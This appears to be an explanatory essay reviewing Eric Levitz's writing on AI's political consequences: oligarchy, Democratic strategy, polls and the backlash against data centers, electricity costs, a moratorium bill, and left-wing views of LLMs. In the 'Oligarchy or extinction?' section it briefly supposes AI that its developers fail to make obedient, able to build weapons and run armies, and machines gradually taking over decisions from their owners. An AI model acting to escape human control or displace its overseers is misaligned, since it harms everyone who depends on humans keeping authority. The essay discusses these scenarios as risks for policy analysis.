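But Levitz mainly worries about whether the people with power would agree to pay. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards says we already know which policies would be useful. She would overhaul unemployment insurance and healthcare, help people move to find work and raise the estate tax. But she says the United States already has plenty of people out of work and has chosen not to help them. If voters and politicians have declined to adopt these policies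 while most people's labor is valuable, it is hard to be confident that they will adopt them once it loses its value.

AI companies have begun to propose ambitious redistribution. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers cannot work, partly because social contracts tend to come from pressure on the powerful. Levitz has a similar view of history, which suggests that a promise from an AI company is worth much less than a law passed while workers can still bargain.

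Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, starts from the same fear in *Why We Need to Tax AI*. She quotes tech executives' warnings that AI could create a "permanent underclass". As the first of several measures, she wants to tax AI and invest the money in people. Levitz prefers a broader approach, taxing all capital like labor. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a tax on AI alone could miss the landlords and energy companies that would also profit from automation. But it might be easier to pass because its target is more obvious.

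### Oligarchy or extinction?

The headline of Levitz's essay goes further than the essay does. He leaves open whether AGI would kill humanity. He calls oligarchy one of the most plausible nightmare scenarios, which doesn't mean it is likelier than extinction, or even likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a similar future, in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats it as a tail risk, an improbable outcome bad enough to take seriously.

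The essay came out ten months before human extinction became a major public concern. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post that drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is one expert's judgment, but he works directly on the problem and his employer has little to gain from his sharing it.

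If Hubinger is even roughly right, Levitz may be worrying about the wrong disaster. An AI able to do every job could also design weapons, run an army and build better AI. If its developers failed to make it obey them, its owners would be in as much danger as everyone else. Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that neither shares in an AI company nor guns would protect anyone, including billionaires.

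Even obedient AI might not keep its owners in charge for long. Drago and Laine imagine companies replacing junior staff, then managers and finally chief executives, because each replacement improves results. Owners would face the same pressure, since a billionaire who insisted on making every important decision would fall behind one who left them to a faster and better-informed machine. Eventually the owners might be in charge only on paper, and they would depend on machines to enforce their property rights. A stable oligarchy therefore requires AI that is capable enough to replace everyone else but remains under its owners' control indefinitely.

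This is a good reason to doubt that an oligarchy would be permanent, but a temporary one could still be terrible. Labor could also lose most of its value well before AI could overpower anyone, because automating office work doesn't require robots. Developers are trying hard to make their systems obedient, and the owners of those systems will have the kind of power Levitz fears unless that effort fails, in which case extinction becomes the more pressing worry.

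The two dangers can call for conflicting policies. Spreading shares in AI companies does nothing to control a dangerous AI system, while restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organizations could give them the power Levitz wants to disperse. Drago and Laine try to avoid this choice by proposing ways to defend against AI catastrophes without centralizing control. They hope that with better defenses, there would be less reason to limit AI to a few organizations.

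## How does Levitz think Democrats and the left should respond to AI?

Levitz thinks Democrats might be wise to get tougher on the AI industry, but he doubts that opposing AI outright would win them many votes. He argued this in December 2025, in *The political backlash to AI is overstated*. Since then the public has turned sharply against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Levitz has not, and in May 2026 he wrote that a data center could be good for some towns.

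### The December essay

Levitz was answering a Politico report in which Democratic lawmakers and consultants urged their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". According to the report, which Low (2025) reposted on his blog, the idea began among progressives and was spreading through the party. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025) had made a similar case that September in *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry*. The people Politico quoted thought Democrats could unite blue-collar and white-collar workers against AI. They argued that voters blamed data centers for high energy costs and feared for their jobs, and that the Trump administration was too close to the tech industry to speak for those voters.

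Levitz agrees that voters are worried. In *What the public really thinks about AI*, the same essay under its other headline, he cites these polls from 2025, among others:

- **Pew, June:** 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.
- **Reuters/Ipsos, August:** 71 percent of voters worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.
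- **Morning Consult, November:** voters favored a ban on data centers near their homes by 41 to 37 percent, and 58 percent thought data centers were partly responsible for rising electricity prices.
- **Gallup:** 80 percent wanted the government to put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of developing AI as quickly as possible, and 9 percent wanted the reverse.

But he thinks other polls show unease and ambivalence more than hatred. Blue Rose Research, David Shor's firm, found that 40.1 percent of people were optimistic about AI and 35.6 percent were pessimistic. Navigator, a left-leaning pollster, found that 49 percent of voters had a favorable view of AI and 41 percent an unfavorable one. In Gallup's polling, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and 56 percent wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Levitz can't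 see how a party could oppose AI "without reservations" and still give voters the advanced AI and research spending they want.

The two sets of polls are compatible. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine but fears for her son's job as a programmer could truthfully tell one pollster that she is optimistic and another that she is more concerned than excited. Either side can therefore cite a poll that supports its view.

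Levitz accuses the liberal commentator Josh Marshall of doing this. Pew had found that only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, Marshall concluded that AI was "running only slightly ahead of child molesters in the public imagination". Levitz replied that only 35 percent had expected a negative effect, so two-thirds thought AI would be positive or neutral. Marshall did exaggerate, but Levitz's figure is generous too, because it counts anyone who was unsure as neutral. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists by two to one.

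### Opposing AI and voting on it

The evidence better supports Levitz on salience, or how much an issue weighs in voters' choices. In December 2025 the Associated Press and NORC asked people to name five problems for the government to prioritize in 2026, and only 3 percent mentioned technology, AI or social media. In Navigator's survey, 7 percent of voters ranked AI among their top five issues. Three-quarters had heard little or nothing about new data centers in their communities.

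As a rough example, suppose 70 out of every 1,000 voters care a lot about AI, and 50 of them want a crackdown while 20 don't. If a tenth of each group would switch parties over the issue, a party that turned against AI would gain five votes and lose two, a net gain of only three in 1,000, even if most of the other 930 voters also dislike AI. If four times as many people cared and they split the same way, the party would gain 20 votes and lose eight. Each of those 12 net votes would also be one fewer for the other party, so the party's lead would grow by 24 votes in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race.

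An anti-AI message could still be useful in ways Levitz doesn't discuss. It might persuade voters that a candidate will stand up to rich companies in general, or bring in volunteers who care intensely about the issue. Issue rankings would not reveal either effect.

A party also gains little from an issue if its opponents take the same side. In the 2026 race for governor of Florida, the Democrat David Jolly and his Republican opponent, Byron Donalds, both ran ads that could have appealed to voters worried about their electricity bills. Jolly said in his ad that "we don't want crime or data centers in our neighborhoods". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Donalds's ad was about data centers and utility rates, and that he presented his position as standing with Trump.

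Levitz allowed that opinion could harden, and he named two likely causes, mass unemployment caused by AI and a financial crash brought on by overinvestment in data centers. Pollsters at The Argument, an online magazine, expected something similar. One of them, Lakshya Jain, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The magazine's own polling contains a hint of the same pattern, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

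### How the December essay has held up

Public opinion turned more firmly against data centers within months, without a crash or mass unemployment. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71 percent of adults opposed having a data center near them, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data centers generate billions. So why is your tax bill going up?* The New Republic reported that 48 percent strongly opposed a nearby data center, and that opposition to nuclear plants had peaked at 63 percent in Gallup's long-running survey.

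Gallup's 71 percent can't be compared directly with the 41 percent who wanted a ban in November, because people can oppose a data center without wanting to ban it. Repeated polls by the same organization show change more reliably. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that opposition in Annenberg's polling had risen from 49 to 61 percent. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes the same shift, starting from a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, that found the public evenly split, with 44 percent supporting data centers.

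In November, voters acted on these views by siding against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), which used CNBC's count. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

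These results are strong evidence that voters oppose data centers but weak evidence that the issue matters much to them. Someone who came to vote for governor could also vote on data centers without feeling strongly about them, and a mild "no" counted as much as a passionate one. The measures also probably reached the ballot mainly where opponents were already well organized.

Americans have also become more negative about AI itself. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) draws that conclusion from five surveys. The Blue Rose and Navigator polls Levitz cites, which leaned slightly positive, no longer reflect public opinion.

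His claim about salience held up longer. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 AI ranked only 29th among Americans' most important issues in a survey by Shor, and that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without any meaningful political action. Axios reported in August that AI was still not a top issue for most voters. AI may have risen in the rankings since September, when a departing Anthropic researcher's warnings made human extinction a much bigger public concern.

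AI could also matter in the Democratic primary before it matters much in a general election, because primary voters tend to follow politics closely. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, calls AI a threshold issue for the 2028 presidential race. A candidate who could win the general election by talking about rent may still need an acceptable position on AI to win the nomination.

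Levitz therefore read the polls of 2025 mostly correctly, and he hedged his conclusion by saying that the operatives' advice might "prove to be sound". His headline looks less accurate now, because by November 2026 local hostility to data centers was extremely strong, though it remained unclear how many votes a party could gain from it.

### Data centers and electricity bills

In *Data centers could actually be good for your hometown* (Vox, 18 May 2026), Levitz accepts that data centers can add to local air pollution and often raise an area's electricity bills, but he thinks activists have greatly exaggerated their effect on water supplies. The benefits he lists are jobs, higher wages and tax revenue, which can let a town lower its property tax rates.

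He concludes that the balance depends on the place. He thinks a data center tends to benefit both residents and the company if the place has sound environmental rules, a robust and fairly clean grid, and a progressive tax code.

The condition about the grid makes sense because a new customer can raise or lower electricity prices. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 5 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the utility has spare capacity and can meet that demand for another $300 million, the price falls to 8.7 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over more electricity. If the utility must build power plants and lines that bring the extra cost to $800 million, the price rises to 12 cents.

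Residents could avoid the increase if the data center paid the whole $800 million. The Trump administration has proposed a "ratepayer protection pledge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, in which companies would promise to keep their data centers from raising other customers' bills. A state regulator could write those terms into the rates that data centers pay, so that residents would not have to rely on a promise.

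The Washington Examiner blames part of the backlash on local governments that collect large sums in taxes from data centers while residents struggle to see what they got in return. If so, a town could satisfy Levitz's conditions and still have angry voters. A visible cut in property taxes might change more minds than a larger sum that goes into the general budget.

Levitz's argument overlaps with abundance politics, the case for making it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure, which Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson popularized in their 2025 book *Abundance*. As The Week's *The ‘abundance’ agenda* explains, supporters think that in the 1970s and 1980s progressives began adding rules that constrained business and stopped development. Barack Obama has been supportive, while Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have objected.

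Levitz likewise weighs the benefits of building against local objections, but his case for data centers is narrower than the abundance agenda. It applies to towns that meet certain conditions, including sound environmental regulation, and doesn't depend on the view that America regulates too much. Someone who supports abundance could also be warier of data centers than he is, since they compete with homes and factories for electricity until there are more power plants.

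### The moratorium bill

In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known figures on the American left, proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. Levitz says the Senate bill would block new AI supercomputing campuses until Congress enacted a long list of regulations and social programs.

Sanders wants to "give democracy a chance to catch up" with the changes AI is bringing. The bill would also give its supporters leverage, because AI companies could not build until the regulations passed and so would have a reason to lobby for them. This fits Levitz's view that ordinary people should secure their share of AI's gains before their labor loses its value.

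*The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, adds the environmental argument that data centers are increasing fossil fuel production and draining water supplies. The group also warns of lost jobs and corporate consolidation, and it opposes letting the industry grow without a clear regulatory framework.

The most obvious cost of a moratorium is lost investment. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the idea, cites a projection that companies will invest up to $7 trillion in data centers by 2030, with about 40 percent of that, or $2.8 trillion, in America. Companies would probably build some of the blocked projects abroad, where the electricity might be dirtier and American regulators would have no authority.

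The leverage could also backfire. Any group of senators able to block one item on the list could keep the moratorium in force, so those who wanted a permanent ban would have a reason to vote against the programs meant to end the moratorium. A pause would also keep out new competitors, making existing data centers more valuable. Their owners include some of the largest technology companies, whose power the left generally wants to reduce.

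Levitz has not endorsed the bill. He distinguishes people who want to slow AI down from people who object to the data centers themselves. He writes that trying to cut off the industry's computing power "makes some sense" if AI really is about to wreck civilization. But he thinks much of the resistance comes from the second group, and his May essay mostly responds to them.

This separation works better for a town than for the country. One town's refusal would barely delay AGI, because the company could build elsewhere, so a town council can reasonably concentrate on air, bills and taxes. Congress can affect the pace of AI nationwide, so it would have to consider the danger Levitz described in November 2025, that AGI would leave most people poor and powerless. The May essay mentions catastrophe only in passing, with a joke about a "robot apocalypse".

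States and towns have moved faster than Congress. Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because she wanted an exception for one project in the struggling town of Jay. By Levitz's count, at least 12 other states were considering a moratorium in May, and four municipalities had banned data centers permanently. He cites Heatmap Pro's estimate that at least 20 projects worth $41.7 billion fell through amid public backlash in the first quarter of 2026. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites Data Center Watch's much higher figure of 75 projects worth $130 billion, which includes projects that were only delayed.

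Democrats remain divided about how far to go in responding to AI. In January, some advocacy groups attacked the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, over the party's new AI policy commission because they thought the commission's leaders were too close to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026) argues that opposition to data centers can unite rural and urban communities behind the party. Gioino's *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (2026), written after the election, argues that Democrats had to lower power bills without stalling the AI investment that helps drive the economy. Gioino's position is the closest of these to Levitz's.

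### Does the left underrate AI?

Dan Kagan-Kans thinks it does. In his February 2026 article for Transformer, he argued that much of the left hates, mocks and ignores AI at once. He traced this to the idea that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which strings together plausible words without understanding them. The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021. Kagan-Kans found versions of the idea in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. He thinks the idea was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys.

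Knowing that LLMs produce text by predicting what comes next doesn't tell us how much they can do. To predict reliably what follows "4,817 times 236 equals", a model must have some way of multiplying. Employers mostly care whether the answer is right, even if philosophers can fairly ask whether the model understands multiplication. By November 2026, Claude was matching human professionals on two in five freelance projects, so the word "autocomplete" is a poor guide to which jobs are at risk.

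The technology writer Brian Merchant replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. If winning means persuading the public, later events have supported his claim, because voters now oppose data centers by large margins and want tighter rules. But much of that opposition comes from people worried about their bills, including many Republicans, and they may not agree with the left about anything else. Kagan-Kans was also making a different complaint, that the left has too few ideas about what to do if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, and winning votes on data centers doesn't address that.

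Other leftists reject the premise. A writer at Aftermath pointed out that the leftists they know love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and objected that Kagan-Kans wrote as if generative AI were the only technology that mattered. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the left hostile to technology in general, but it doesn't address whether the left is wrong about generative AI.

Bracy takes a position between Kagan-Kans and Merchant in *The Critics are Right*. She thinks progressives could define the politics of AI but need to "get our story straight". A New York Times columnist made this point more harshly in May in *The left need sharper AI politics*, describing left-wing talk about AI as "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme".

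Gyauch-Lewis and Moran's article illustrates the problem. Its summary describes AI as both "worker-immiserating" and an "economic bubble in waiting". Both could be true for a while, if employers replaced people with machines that did the work badly. But governments should prepare for the two dangers differently. If AI is a bubble, they should worry about pension funds and households left paying for power plants nobody needs. If AI can do most office work, they should worry about who owns it and what everyone else will live on.

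Levitz has written no essay on this dispute, so his position must be inferred from his other writing. He rejects the idea that LLMs are trivial, since he calls their abilities astounding, and he has proposed ways to spread the ownership of capital before AGI arrives. On those points he is close to Kagan-Kans. He is more skeptical than many AI executives that office workers will soon lose their jobs. In his December essay, he criticizes "progressive consultants and pundits" for misreading polls, a much less serious charge than ignoring AI.
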